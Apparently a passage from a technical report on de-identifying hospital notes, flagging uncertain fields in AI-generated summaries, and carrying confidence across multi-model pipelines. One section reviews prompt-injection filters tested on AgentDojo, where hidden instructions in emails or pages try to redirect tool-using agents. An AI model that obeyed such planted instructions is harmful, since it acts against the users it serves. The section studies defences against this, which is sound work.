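The cancer notes contained many local identifiers, such as "TCH" for Texas Children's Hospital, which made up 61 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 211 misses. When Palacios and colleagues described four kinds of local identifier in the prompt, these misses fell from 61 to 13, but overall precision dropped from 88.1% to 80.7%. Adding examples of text to leave alone raised precision to 82.9% and reduced recall only slightly. The team wrote these prompts after studying errors on the same notes, so the gain would probably be smaller at another hospital.

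The models had also removed 414 items that the human annotators hadn't marked. An expert checked 49 instances and judged all of them to be real identifiers. The researchers then relabelled the ten notes where the models and the annotators disagreed most. Sonnet 4.6's recall with the basic prompt fell from 97.2% to 84.7% on those notes, although its output was no worse. The drop doesn't apply to the whole collection because the ten notes were extreme cases. But a hospital can't accept a published recall figure without question if the annotators may have missed the same identifiers as the software.

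Smaller models can do very well on the kind of text they were trained on. In *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification* (2026), three fine-tuned BERT-family models, which are far smaller than most language models, reached 99% on both measures. Builtjes, Bosma and colleagues (2026), in *GHMSCHRFT*, trained a similar model on 3,941 Dutch medical reports, and it found 98.6% of identifiers in reports from a hospital outside its training data. On a different set of Dutch reports, OpenAI's Privacy Filter, which was trained mainly on English text, found 34% of identifiers.

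Combining detectors can help when they fail on different items. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) reports that a language model and a specialised name detector together found more than either did alone. A second pass by a similar model is less promising. Palacios and colleagues tried 14 more elaborate arrangements, and none had a better balance of recall and precision than a single pass with a good prompt. About a fifth of the misses were common to their four best models.

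### How misses add up over a document

If a sanitiser finds each identifier with probability r, and a document contains n of them, the chance that at least one stays in is:

P(at least one missed) = 1 − rⁿ

At 99% recall and 50 identifiers, this is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

| Recall | 5 identifiers | 50 identifiers | 200 identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 23% | 92% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 5% | 39% | 87% |
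| 99.9% | 0.5% | 5% | 18% |

The formula assumes that misses are independent, but they usually aren't. Software that doesn't recognise an unusual surname will probably miss it every time it appears. In the main Dutch test, reports averaged five identifiers and recall was about 98.5%, so the formula predicts at least one miss in about 7% of reports. Builtjes and colleagues found misses in 50 of the 980 reports, or 5%. In 32 of those 50, only a useless fragment remained, such as one digit of a date.

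Long hospital notes are harder to clean completely. In *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers*, Osborne, Trotter and colleagues (2025) ran simulations on notes that often held hundreds of critical identifiers, such as names, phone numbers and record numbers. Even with a miss rate of one in a thousand, 27.1% of documents still contained at least one identifier.

A sanitiser can't point to the identifiers it missed, but it can estimate how many there are. If it finds a share r of the items of some type, then:

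expected misses = items found × (1 − r) ÷ r

If a sanitiser finds 40 dates with 99% recall and 10 names with 95% recall, it has probably missed 0.4 dates and 0.5 names, or about one item in total. The calculation needs a separate recall figure for each type because recall varies widely between types. In *SHIELD* (2026), four language models each caught about 99% of the text in dates, but between 78% and 95% of the text in ID numbers. The estimate will be too low if the recall figures come from incomplete labels or from another hospital.

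### Four ways to replace a span

What the reader can tell about a removal depends on what the sanitiser puts in place of the removed text. The table shows four versions of "Mr Reid came in on 12 March."

| Method | Output | What the reader can tell | Cost to later analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent deletion | "Came in." | Nothing | A removed fact looks like one that nobody recorded |
| Blank mark | "[removed] came in on [removed]." | Something is missing | Names and dates look the same |
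| Typed placeholder | "[NAME] came in on [DATE]." | What kind of detail is missing | The order and spacing of events disappear |
| Realistic substitute | "Mr Cole came in on 9 May." | Nothing | Conclusions based on the name or date may be false |

A typed placeholder is the best default for a reader who has to act on the text. It also makes some over-removal easy to spot, as in "[NAME]'s disease". Numbering the placeholders, as in "[NAME_1]" and "[NAME_2]", lets the reader keep track of who is who.

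Realistic substitutes keep the text natural, but they can change its medical meaning. Builtjes and colleagues illustrate their system with a chest scan that looks unchanged since an earlier one. The two scans are about three months apart in the original report but almost sixteen months apart in the version with substitute dates. "Unchanged" is much more reassuring over sixteen months than over three. Moving all the dates in a report by the same number of days would avoid this problem.

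Over-removal is also more dangerous with substitutes, because the sanitiser replaces a correct detail with a false one. In the Dutch tests, 110 of 6,734 detected spans didn't overlap an identifier, about one for every 12 reports. If one of those was a measurement that the model mistook for an ID number, the report would now contain an invented measurement.

Replacing identifiers affects some programs that read the text more than others. Osborne and colleagues ran a fine-tuned medical language model on notes with the original identifiers, with placeholders and with three kinds of substitute. Its scores for finding conditions and working out whose they were stayed within about two points. The researchers reported no significant difference, but their test checks whether scores follow a bell curve, not whether the methods differ. An older program that looks for genetic markers gave different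 results on 5 of 144 documents. In one emergency department note, it apparently misread "ER" as the estrogen receptor, a breast cancer marker, but only after the identifiers had changed.

### When a mark gives something away

A mark can reveal part of what the sanitiser removed. "Transferred from [PRISON]" hides the prison's name but shows that the patient was in one, so "[LOCATION]" would be safer. If a clinic masks the HIV field only for patients who have a result, readers can infer from "masked" that there was a test. Masking the field for every patient avoids this, though staff who need to know whether a test took place will have to look elsewhere. Bars that black out names should have a fixed length, because readers can rule out long names if the bar is short.

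Marks also make it easier to find what the sanitiser missed. *Scalable and Robust Clinical Text De-Identification Tools*, a grant summary from 2012, gives the example of a note in which placeholders have replaced a man's name and age, but his son's name, "Doug", remains. It stands out because it is now the only name in the sentence. If the sanitiser instead invents details for the father, such as "Mr Jones, aged 64", a reader has no reason to think that "Doug" is any more real than "Jones".

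The "hiding in plain sight" method replaces the identifiers a sanitiser finds with realistic substitutes, which make the ones it missed harder to spot. Carrell, Malin and colleagues (2012), in *Hiding in plain sight*, tested it on 81 medical notes with three readers and estimated that the substitutes conceal about 90% of leftover identifiers. A sanitiser with 94% recall misses 6% of identifiers, so concealing 90% of those would leave 0.6% exposed. They called the study a pilot and asked for larger tests. *The Stanford Medicine data science ecosystem for clinical and translational research* describes the method in use at one large medical centre.

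In the Dutch study, a harder test of the idea, five readers searched 100 reports for real identifiers among more than a thousand substitutes. They knew that some real identifiers might remain, but the best reader found only 3 of 21, and all five together found 5. Each reader also wrongly marked between 24 and 55 passages. These detection rates are rough because there were only 21 leaks, and software can do better than people. Osborne and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a machine-learning attack could expose two thirds of leaked identifiers.

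Their own method tries to hide leaks better by varying the substitutes within a document. If "Sandy" becomes "Sara" five times and the software misses the sixth mention, the remaining "Sandy" is easy to spot. Their program keeps the previous invented name half the time and otherwise picks a new one, so the real name is one of several. In the simulation with a miss rate of one in a thousand, this cut the share of leaking documents from 27.1% to 0.1%. But that figure counts a leak only when the real name appears more often than the most repeated invented one. A neighbour who knows Sandy might recognise her from a single mention. The method would also be a poor choice for a doctor, because the patient's name would keep changing.

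### What to tell the reader and what to log

The hospital can avoid much of the conflict by giving different versions of the text to those who act on it and those who study it. Doctors, receptionists and scheduling programs should get typed placeholders, which show that a detail is missing, because substitutes could lead them to the wrong patient or the wrong week. Access controls can limit the harm from a missed name. Substitutes make more sense for researchers who study thousands of notes, since they seldom need any one patient's name or exact dates and the notes may be shared far outside the hospital.

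Researchers still need to know that the details are false. Osborne and colleagues begin each file with a notice that synthetic text has replaced the personal information. They did this for legal reasons, in case an invented name matched a real person, but the notice also works as a flag for the whole document. It probably does little to help readers spot real details that the software missed, since the Dutch readers knew about the substitutes and still found few leaks. The notice should also warn that the software sometimes replaces medical details by mistake.

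The more precise information can go into a restricted log at the hospital. For each removal, the log could record the position in the original, the type and the score. It should also include spans that scored just below the threshold, because they are the most likely misses. The expected number of misses would help whoever decides whether to release the notes, but readers outside the hospital have no use for it, and it could encourage someone to search for the missed details.

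Such a log is also a risk. The Dutch system can produce a list that matches every original detail to its substitute. A hospital can then send text to outside software and restore the real names and dates in the result, but anyone who steals the list can do the same. A log that holds only positions and types would reveal much less without the original letter. If a researcher suspects an error, such as a disease nobody has heard of, the hospital can check that passage and answer without sharing the log.

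### Filters that remove instructions

Some sanitisers remove instructions instead of personal data, to protect AI systems from prompt injection, where someone hides instructions to the model in a web page, email or document. But legitimate documents contain instructions too. A discharge letter may contain instructions for the practice to repeat an X-ray, stop a drug and book a visit in six weeks, and a filter that removed those lines would delete the most important part of the letter.

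*PISanitizer* (2025) describes a filter that can't tell harmless instructions from harmful ones. The researchers tried it on AgentDojo, a standard test for AI agents that use tools such as email and banking. They examined 13 cases in which the filter made the agent less useful, and in 11 of them the text being filtered contained legitimate instructions that the task required. Under attack, the filter still raised the agent's score for useful work from 0.40 to 0.67. But counting failed tasks understates over-removal, because it misses lost instructions that the task didn't depend on.

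Only some filters indicate what they remove. *CausalArmor* (2026) prompts its cleaning model to return only the cleaned text, with no explanation. The method in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) removes suspicious sentences and joins the rest in their original order. If either filter removed the request for a follow-up visit from a discharge letter, the practice would see a normal-looking letter without the request.

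*SPILLWAY* (2026) replaces the text it removes with a marker or placeholder, and keeps the removed instructions for a later security check. It can also remove legitimate text. When it finds a passage addressed to the AI agent, it removes everything from there to the end of that tool's output. It also replaces claims that a payee's bank account has changed, which would include a genuine notice from a supplier. The placeholder at least gives the agent a reason to ask a person before paying into the old account.

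The privacy argument against marking removals is much weaker here, since the filter isn't meant to protect anyone's identity. A short note that the filter removed a possible instruction therefore seems a sensible default. The note shouldn't quote the removed text, because the model would then read the instruction. A person can check the original in a log the model can't access, and if the missing line turns out to be "book a visit in six weeks", the practice can still book the visit.

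## Choosing the form of the flag

A summariser can express doubt through a hedging word, a number, a status code, a list of possible values or a link to the evidence. The best choice depends mainly on whether a program or a person will read the flag, since a program can't easily process "possibly" and a receptionist would find it hard to act on a figure like 0.48.

Suppose the scheduling program has a rule that anyone taking more than 20 mg of the drug needs a blood test before the follow-up visit. The table shows the smudged dose in all five forms.

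| Form | The smudged dose | What the scheduling program could do | What the reader loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging words | "Possibly 50 mg" | Reject the text, or take "50 mg" and drop "possibly" | How likely 50 mg is, and the other reading |
| Number | 50 mg, confidence 0.48 | Compare 0.48 with a threshold and hold the booking | The other reading, and the reason for the doubt |
| Status code | No value, "illegible" | Ask a receptionist to ring the ward | Both readings |
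| Listed alternatives | 5 mg or 50 mg | Apply its rule to both doses and find that the answers differ | The reason for the doubt |
| Link to the evidence | "See page 1, line 12" | Show that part of the scan to a receptionist | Any value that a program could use |

Listing the alternatives lets the program check whether the uncertainty affects its decision. If the rule required a blood test above 3 mg instead of 20 mg, the patient would need one under either reading, and the program could book it while someone else checked the dose.

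The costs differ too. A hedge takes one word and anyone can read it. A number is only useful if somebody has checked enough documents to calibrate it, and a status code works only if both sides use the same list. A list of alternatives can mislead if the true dose isn't on it. A link requires the hospital to keep the scan and let the reader open it, which may defeat the purpose of removing the patient's name. (Doubt can also pass between models in their internal states, but neither a receptionist nor ordinary software can read it there.)

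### How well models choose their hedges

The summariser should copy the doctor's "possible" from the letter, but a hedge on the dose has to convey the summariser's own doubt. Most tests of how well models express their own doubt use factual questions rather than summaries, and the results are poor.

Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, tested 16 models, all of them now old. To estimate a model's internal confidence in a claim, they sampled 20 more answers to the same question and measured how many agreed with it. Another model rated how decisive the claim sounded. Both scales run from 0 to 1, and the match for an answer is:

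match = 1 − average over claims of |decisiveness − confidence|

The researchers then averaged the matches so that every level of confidence counted equally. When the models weren't asked to express uncertainty, they scored between 0.36 and 0.54. The best simple prompt for each task raised the scores to between 0.50 and 0.62.

The MetaFaith method adds an instruction that describes the model as good at sensing its own uncertainty and gives examples of hedges. It raised GPT-4o-mini's score on one set of questions from 0.57 to 0.75. The examples alone raised it to about 0.69, roughly two thirds of the gain. Human judges preferred MetaFaith answers to those from a simple prompt 83% of the time.

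These scores are less impressive than they look. A model that never hedged would have a decisiveness of 1 and score 0.5. A model that called every answer fifty-fifty would be off by 0 to 0.5, averaging 0.25, and score 0.75. GPT-4o-mini could therefore have matched or beaten its best result by hedging every answer in the same way, though its actual hedges may still have been more informative.

Newer models were not much better. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) used the MetaFaith prompts and a refined version of the measure. GPT-5 scored 0.61, Gemini 3 Flash 0.66 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70. The study doesn't cover their successors.

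The same team trained four small open models to attach a confidence score to each sentence. The training rewarded scores that matched the model's internal confidence, and gave good answers more weight when the model also predicted how close that match would be. A separate model then turned the confidence scores into hedges. The finished text from the two largest models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, scored 0.82 and 0.83.

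That is a real improvement, but its size is uncertain. Llama's starting scores on all ten datasets are identical to those in the 2025 paper, which used the older measure, so the researchers may not have recalculated them. After training, these two models also got only 41% and 57% of answers right, compared with 69% to 78% for the three large ones. A hospital may well prefer a summariser that makes fewer errors to one that flags its uncertainty better but makes many.

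Separating the confidence estimate from the choice of words seems a good idea in any case. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) estimate the confidence of an answer, adjust it to match observed accuracy, and look up hedges that convey about that much confidence. A model then rewrites the answer with one of them. In tests on five open models, the method reduced the calibration error of the wording by up to 58%. When the researchers gave the rewriting model the confidence estimate without the list of hedges, its wording followed the estimate much less closely. The tests used three small language models instead of human readers, so we don't know whether people would interpret the hedges the same way.

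A hospital might instead try to learn what a particular model means by "probably", even if nobody else uses the word that way. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this on 13 models by calculating the average internal confidence behind each phrase. For GPT-5, values learned from one set of questions differed from its confidence by an average of 0.11 on new questions from the same set and 0.26 on other sets. Phrases also had similar values, which makes them hard to tell apart.

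The models' rankings of phrases looked consistent across tasks partly because they included sentences with no hedge. Removing those sentences lowered the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B from 0.88 to 0.27. A glossary of a model's hedges based on typed letters could therefore be wrong for handwritten letters.

### What people take the words to mean

Even a model that used its hedges consistently could mislead people who read them differently. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined older studies to find the probability that people attach to each of 115 phrases. They then fitted probabilities for GPT-4o, an old model, to its record of right and wrong answers on science questions.

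| Phrase | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| Very likely | 0.853 | 0.355 |
| Likely | 0.655 | 0.000 |
| I think | 0.630 | 0.710 |

The GPT-4o column reflects how well each phrase predicted a right answer, which may differ from how the model would interpret the phrase in someone else's writing. The values in the published table run from exactly 0 to exactly 1, so the researchers may have stretched them to fill the scale. The order of the phrases is probably more trustworthy than the numbers, and it is worrying because people take "very likely" as a stronger claim than "I think", but GPT-4o's answers were more reliable when it wrote "I think".

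People also interpret hedges differently. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) collected 50,000 ratings of 10,000 hedged sentences. They kept only ratings within one standard deviation of careful raters' average for sentences of the same intended strength. This left 12,762 ratings, and only 1,622 sentences had three or more. Some raters were careless, and sentences meant to be equally strong may not have been, so these figures overstate the disagreement. Still, a hospital shouldn't expect every receptionist to interpret "probably 50 mg" the same way.

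Numbers avoid the problem of interpretation, but the model can still give the wrong one. Tao and colleagues compared numbers and hedges for gpt-5-mini on three sets of factual questions, using a small trained model to convert the hedges into scores.

| Questions | Calibration error (ECE), hedges | ECE, numbers | AUC, hedges | AUC, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
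| NQ-Open | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| PopQA | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.79 |

The numbers were better calibrated than the hedges on only one of the three sets, but they separated right answers from wrong ones at least as well on all of them. A stated number therefore seems more useful for deciding which field to check first than for telling a doctor how likely a dose is to be right.

### Words with fixed meanings

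One remedy is to give each word an official probability range. *Intelligence Community Directive 203*, a US standard for intelligence analysis, does this, and so does the guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives its report authors.

| US intelligence term | Range | IPCC term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Very likely | 90–100% |
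| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The two scales define the same terms differently. An intelligence analyst would call an event with an 85% chance "very likely", but a climate scientist would call it only "likely". The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". A summariser that borrows either scale has to tell the reader which one it is using.

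The intelligence directive and the IPCC guidance also separate how likely an event is from how much confidence there is in that judgement. Under the directive, analysts must not combine a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. The IPCC grades confidence from "very low" to "very high", based on the evidence and how well it agrees. A summary similarly needs to separate the doctor's doubt from the summariser's own.

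Official ranges don't help much if readers can't see them. In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues gave 924 people statements that used the intelligence terms. Without the ranges, 32% of interpretations matched the standard, compared with 66% when the range appeared in brackets after each term. Putting the ranges in a pop-up or behind a link brought no substantial improvement.

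*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) reports a similar result for climate statements in 24 countries. People took the IPCC's probability terms to mean values closer to 50% than intended, and adding the numerical ranges brought their answers closer to the official meanings. A summariser that has to use a probability word should therefore print the range beside it. Even with the range printed, about a third of the interpretations in the intelligence experiment fell outside it.

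Some models can choose the right word from such a scale. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models sets of 100 probability estimates and asked them to describe each set with one of the seven IPCC likelihood terms. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on a measure where 1 means that stronger words always go with higher probabilities. Its choices were also close to the terms' official meanings, with an average error of 0.08. Most of the other models, which were smaller, had average errors of 0.24 to 0.41.

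The models did much worse when asked how uncertain each set of estimates was, on a scale from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain". GPT-5.4 scored 0.37, or 0.57 with a different definition of uncertainty. The test itself may partly explain this, because the models saw one set at a time, and even the most scattered estimates had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points. A model that couldn't compare the sets could reasonably rate all of them "somewhat certain".

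Telling the models the correct summary figures didn't improve their choice of words, so their difficulty is in turning a number into a word. Where a calibrated number exists, ordinary code should choose the word, because it can use a table of ranges and will never confuse "likely" with "very likely".

### Codes for missing values

A status code gives the reason information is missing rather than a probability. HL7's list of reasons for absent data, part of its FHIR standard for exchanging health records, covers some of the gaps in the letter. "Masked" fits the patient's name. "Unknown" is the right code for the allergies. "Not asked" would be a guess, since the doctor may have asked and not written down the answer.

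The list has no code for a smudge or for two conflicting dates. "Unknown" could cover both, but the receptionist wouldn't know whether to find a cleaner copy or ask the doctor which date is correct. A hospital that adopts the codes will therefore have to add a few of its own. FHIR's format for observations, such as test results, also allows either a value or a reason for its absence, but not both. This rule prevents a program from reading a value that the sender has marked as missing, but it also means a doubtful value needs a separate place.

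A good list of codes is useless if the form doesn't accept them. Suppose an unconstrained model would write "illegible" with a probability of 0.9, "50" with 0.06 and "5" with 0.04. If the dose field is required and accepts only numbers, the software blocks "illegible" and rescales the other two, so the probability of "50" becomes 0.06 ÷ 0.10, or 0.6. The model has no new information about the dose, but "50" now looks more likely to be right than wrong. A clerk who can't submit a form until every box is full may also enter a guess.

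A model allowed to answer "unknown" can overuse it, as Qwen3.5-9B did in Vera Zúñiga's tests. The summariser should therefore have to give a reason for every unknown, and a location when the reason is "illegible", so that a reviewer can check whether the writing is unreadable.

### A complete record

No single form does everything, but one record can hold several of them. The smudged dose might look like this, where "null" means that the field is empty:

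```json
{
  "field": "dose",
  "value": null,
  "unit": "mg",
  "status": "unresolved",
  "reason": "illegible",
  "alternatives": [
    { "value": 5, "confidence": 0.48 },
    { "value": 50, "confidence": 0.48 }
  ],
  "source": {
    "document": "discharge letter",
    "page": 1,
    "line": 12,
    "text": "5[?] mg daily"
  }
}
```

The two confidence values add up to 0.96, and the remaining 0.04 covers any other dose. The values should come from a calibrated estimate of reading errors.

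Leaving the main value empty is the most important choice here. If the record gave the value as 50 with the status "doubtful", a program that ignored the status would use 50 mg. With an empty value, the same program has no dose to use and will probably stop. A badly written program can still turn an empty allergy field into "none", so the scheduling program should have to read the status before anything else.

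The other fields follow the same pattern:

| Field | Value | Status | Reason or alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | "Possible pneumonia" | Read | None needed |
| Allergies | Empty | Absent | Not mentioned in the letter |
| Follow-up | Empty | Unresolved | The letter gives both two weeks and six weeks |
| Name | Empty | Removed | Privacy filter |

The diagnosis counts as "read" because the summariser copied it reliably. The doctor's doubt stays in the value, in the doctor's own words.

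*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes a similar record for invoices and bank statements but does not test it. The record stores the exact text separately from its interpretation. If a bank statement shows a payment as "(480,000.00)", where the brackets mean a negative amount, the record keeps that text alongside the figure −480,000. If the figure is positive instead, a reviewer can check the stored text to see whether the software misread the page or misinterpreted the brackets. Lonkar also warns against silently repairing uncertain text during interpretation, for example by changing "5[?]" to "50".

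The same proposal treats a missing confidence score as "unavailable" instead of zero. If the scheduling program read missing scores as 0, it would hold every booking from a summariser that doesn't produce scores, and if it read them as 1, it would hold none of them. So the hospital has to decide separately what to do with fields that have no score.

A program can enforce the structure of the record, but it can't make the contents true.

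| What a program can enforce | What it can't guarantee |
|---|---|
| The status comes from the agreed list | The status is correct |
| The value is empty unless the status is "read" | A value marked "read" is right |
| An unresolved field has at least two alternatives | The true value is among them |
| The quoted text appears at the stated place in a typed letter | The text supports the value |
| Each confidence score is between 0 and 1, or "unavailable" | The scores match observed accuracy |

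The summariser could satisfy every rule in the left column by marking the dose as "read" and writing 50. Code can make this harder by setting some statuses itself. For example, it can change the status to "unresolved" whenever two readings of the dose disagree, whatever the summariser wrote.

### Why a general disclaimer isn't enough

Putting "AI-generated, may contain errors" at the top of every summary can't help a reader tell good summaries from bad ones, because the notice appears on both. The notice is accurate, and a hospital could avoid most of this work by using it. The label on the London patient's file, "generated by Annie AI", was even less specific.

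A general disclaimer also doesn't show which part of a record to check. Suppose a record has 20 fields and only the dose is in doubt, because it is smudged on the scan. If each check costs £5, a receptionist who takes the disclaimer seriously would spend £100 checking every field, and one who doesn't would check nothing. With a flag on the dose, the receptionist would know to check that field, and could tell from the reason code that it may be better to ring the ward than to reread the scan.

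Some flags belong at the top of the document because they don't apply to any particular claim. If the summariser never opened the second page, no field can hold a flag for what was on it. A notice that a sanitiser has replaced real names with invented ones also belongs at the top. These flags should still be specific, such as "page 2 of 2 not read".

A drawback of detailed records is their length. The entry for the dose takes 17 lines, whereas a careless summary would give only "50 mg". Few people would read 20 entries like that for each patient, and if the records go to a language model, the entries would take up space in its input.

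The program can store every entry in full but show the receptionist a single line, such as "Dose unreadable: 5 or 50 mg. Ring the ward." Fields the summariser read without difficulty can appear as plain values. A second model can receive the same short version and request the full entry when necessary.

The short version still has to include whatever the reader needs to act safely. In the intelligence experiment, the ranges lost most of their benefit when they were moved into a pop-up or behind a link, and a second possible dose could easily lose its benefit in the same way. The line number and confidence scores can go behind a link, but both doses should be visible where the receptionist expects to see one.

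## Passing flags through several handoffs

A flag on the smudged dose may pass through several programs before it reaches the receptionist. One model reads the scan, a second writes the summary, a third plans the visit, and any of them can drop the flag. The best protection is probably to have ordinary code carry the flags beside the text, where no model can rewrite them. Researchers have also tested passing on a model's internal states and calculating how much risk each step inherits from earlier ones.

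### How a near-tie turns into a clean answer

A program that receives a model's output usually expects a single value, so the model has to choose one even when several look about equally good. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent (a model that works in several steps and can use tools) choosing between three search queries.

| | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Sent to the search engine |
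|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident choice | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 | Query 1 |
| Near-tie | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.30 | Query 1 |

Entropy, which measures how widely the probabilities spread, is 0.23 for the confident choice and 1.10 for the near-tie, about the maximum for three options. The agent sends the search engine the same query in both cases, so this difference is lost. A later step can still estimate how risky the query looks, but if it uses only the query, its estimate must be the same in both cases.

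Shi and colleagues call this confidence laundering, because an uncertain choice comes to look as reliable as a firm one. In one of their invented examples, a user asks where the composer of the soundtrack for *The Dark Knight* was born. The film had two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard, but the agent's notes for the next step mention only Zimmer and his birth in Germany. The notes are accurate but incomplete, so a fact-check would probably pass them, and nothing in them would prompt the next step to check which composer the user meant.

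The same thing happens if a model is unsure whether a dose is 5 or 50 mg and passes on "50 mg". But laundering can only hide doubt that the model had. If a stray mark made the model confident in the wrong dose, there is no doubt to pass on, so a better handoff won't help.

The researchers also report that adding an uncertainty signal to the handoff reduced overconfidence in every downstream model they tried. They don't explain how they measured overconfidence in that test, so it's hard to say how much the signal would help in practice.

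### Carrying doubt in a model's internal states

The paper's main proposal is to send the next model hidden states as well as text. Hidden states are the long lists of numbers that a language model computes from the text it reads, and they may retain some information about the alternatives it rejected.

To test this, Shi and colleagues had a small model, Qwen-1.5B, answer each question 20 times by searching the web. They labelled the model as uncertain on a question when its answers had many different meanings. A second program then had to work out from one of four kinds of handoff whether the model had been uncertain.

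| What the program received | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| The answer and a score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| The answer and a description of the doubt | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| The answer and hidden states | 0.874 | 89.3% |

Hidden states did best by a wide margin, and the researchers argue that a single score loses too much information. Their test can't show that, because the labels come from a single number, the spread of the 20 answers. If the handoff had included that number, the program could have recovered every label. The score they passed on, which the paper describes only as a compact, confidence-like signal, must have been a poor estimate of the spread. Hidden states are more practical to use, though, because reading them takes one run and measuring the spread takes 20.

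The accuracy figures also need a baseline. In a related analysis of 600 questions, the model counted as uncertain on about 79%. If the main test had a similar mix, a program that always answered "uncertain" would have been as accurate as the written description and more accurate than the score. The same analysis found almost no difference between questions labelled easy, medium and hard, so a downstream reader can't replace a missing flag by guessing which questions the model found difficult.

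The paper concedes that people can't easily inspect hidden states, so a hospital would still need a readable version. It also concedes that the receiving model has to be compatible with the one that produced them, and many systems combine models from different companies that don't expose their internals. The paper doesn't discuss a further problem with privacy. Hidden states computed from the original letter might contain the name that the sanitiser was supposed to remove, and nobody could check by reading them.

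A compromise is to train a small classifier that turns the hidden states into a score that any program can read. This loses most of the extra detail, but it is probably the most useful version for a hospital that runs its own open model.

*LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later and fuller system from the same group, passes on a list of candidate answers, each with a weight and part of the model's hidden state. As new evidence arrives, the receiving model moves weight from one candidate to another. If the list held 5 mg and 50 mg, a pharmacy record showing 5 mg tablets should move most of the weight to 5 mg. For open-ended questions, an "other" category keeps some weight in case the right answer isn't on the list.

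They tested LProp with Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B on four sets of questions. In all eight combinations, it separated right answers from wrong ones better than four rival methods, and its answers were the most accurate. On yes-or-no questions with Qwen3-8B, its AUC was 0.80, compared with 0.70 for AUQ, the next best method. AUQ keeps written notes on the model's confidence and asks the model to reflect on them. LProp used 61% fewer tokens than AUQ on average.

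Some of that lead may come from training, since LProp was trained on labelled answers for each model and type of question and not all of its rivals were. Comparisons with stripped-down versions of LProp are more informative. With Qwen3-8B, the full version got more answers right on all four sets than versions that passed on only the candidates' probabilities or a 128-token text summary. So hidden states do seem to help when the receiver has been trained to use them. However, a receiver trained for one model may need retraining for another, such as each time a hospital changes its summariser.

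### Working out how much risk a step inherits

A simpler approach is to keep a running score of how likely each step's output is to be wrong. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, combine the chance that a step makes a new mistake with the chance that it takes over an old one:

r = 1 − (1 − u) × (1 − α₁r₁) × (1 − α₂r₂) × …

Here r is the total risk at this step and u is the chance of a new mistake. The earlier outputs it uses have total risks r₁, r₂ and so on, and each α is the chance that the step accepts the corresponding output if that output is wrong. Multiplying the brackets gives the chance that nothing goes wrong, and subtracting that from 1 gives the risk.

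Suppose one model guesses the smudged dose, a second summarises the letter and a third plans the visit. The guess has a 50% chance of being wrong. The other two models rarely make mistakes of their own, but each accepts a wrong dose 90% of the time.

| Step | u | α | Total risk r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the scan | 0.50 | None | 0.50 |
| Write the summary | 0.05 | 0.9 | 1 − 0.95 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.50) = 0.48 |
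| Plan the visit | 0.05 | 0.9 | 1 − 0.95 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.48) = 0.46 |

Scoring only the last step would put the risk at 5%, but the actual risk is 46%. If the summariser instead rang the ward and so accepted a wrong dose only one time in ten, the risk would fall to 10% after the summary and 13% after the plan.

Nobody knows α while the system is running, so each model reports how far it accepted the earlier output. When an earlier answer was wrong, the next model repeated the error 5% of the time at the lowest level of reported acceptance and 97% at the highest. Although the reports were informative, most of the benefit often came from simply carrying the earlier scores forward. On medical exam questions, with Qwen3-8B models working in a chain, the last model's stated confidence had an AUC of 0.600. Adding inherited risk with every α set to 1 raised it to 0.785, and using the reported values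 instead raised it only to 0.791.

That was one of the larger gains. In the main tests, adding inherited risk improved the AUC for the final answer in 52 of 54 comparisons, with a median gain of about 7%. It also helped identify mistakes in the middle of a chain. All the models were small and open, with at most 14 billion parameters, so we don't know how much a stronger model would benefit.

One of the paper's examples shows where the formula can go wrong. Four painters each work three eighths of a day, every day for three weeks, and the question is how many hours each one works. Two models divided the right answer, 189, by four and got 47.25, while a third got it right. A summarising model followed the majority and estimated its risk of error at only 0.10. The formula raised this to 0.469, which was a much better warning.

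However, the formula treats the two wrong answers as independent, though both models made the same mistake. If two models copied the same smudged dose and the summariser accepted both copies, the formula would put the inherited risk at 75%, but the actual risk would still be 50%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail.

The formula also doesn't penalise rejecting a correct answer. The summarising model reported an acceptance of 0.30 for the model that got 189. If it had reported 0.90, the calculated risk would have risen slightly, from 0.469 to 0.486. The researchers tested how well the scores rank errors, not whether a score of 0.469 means a 47% chance of error.

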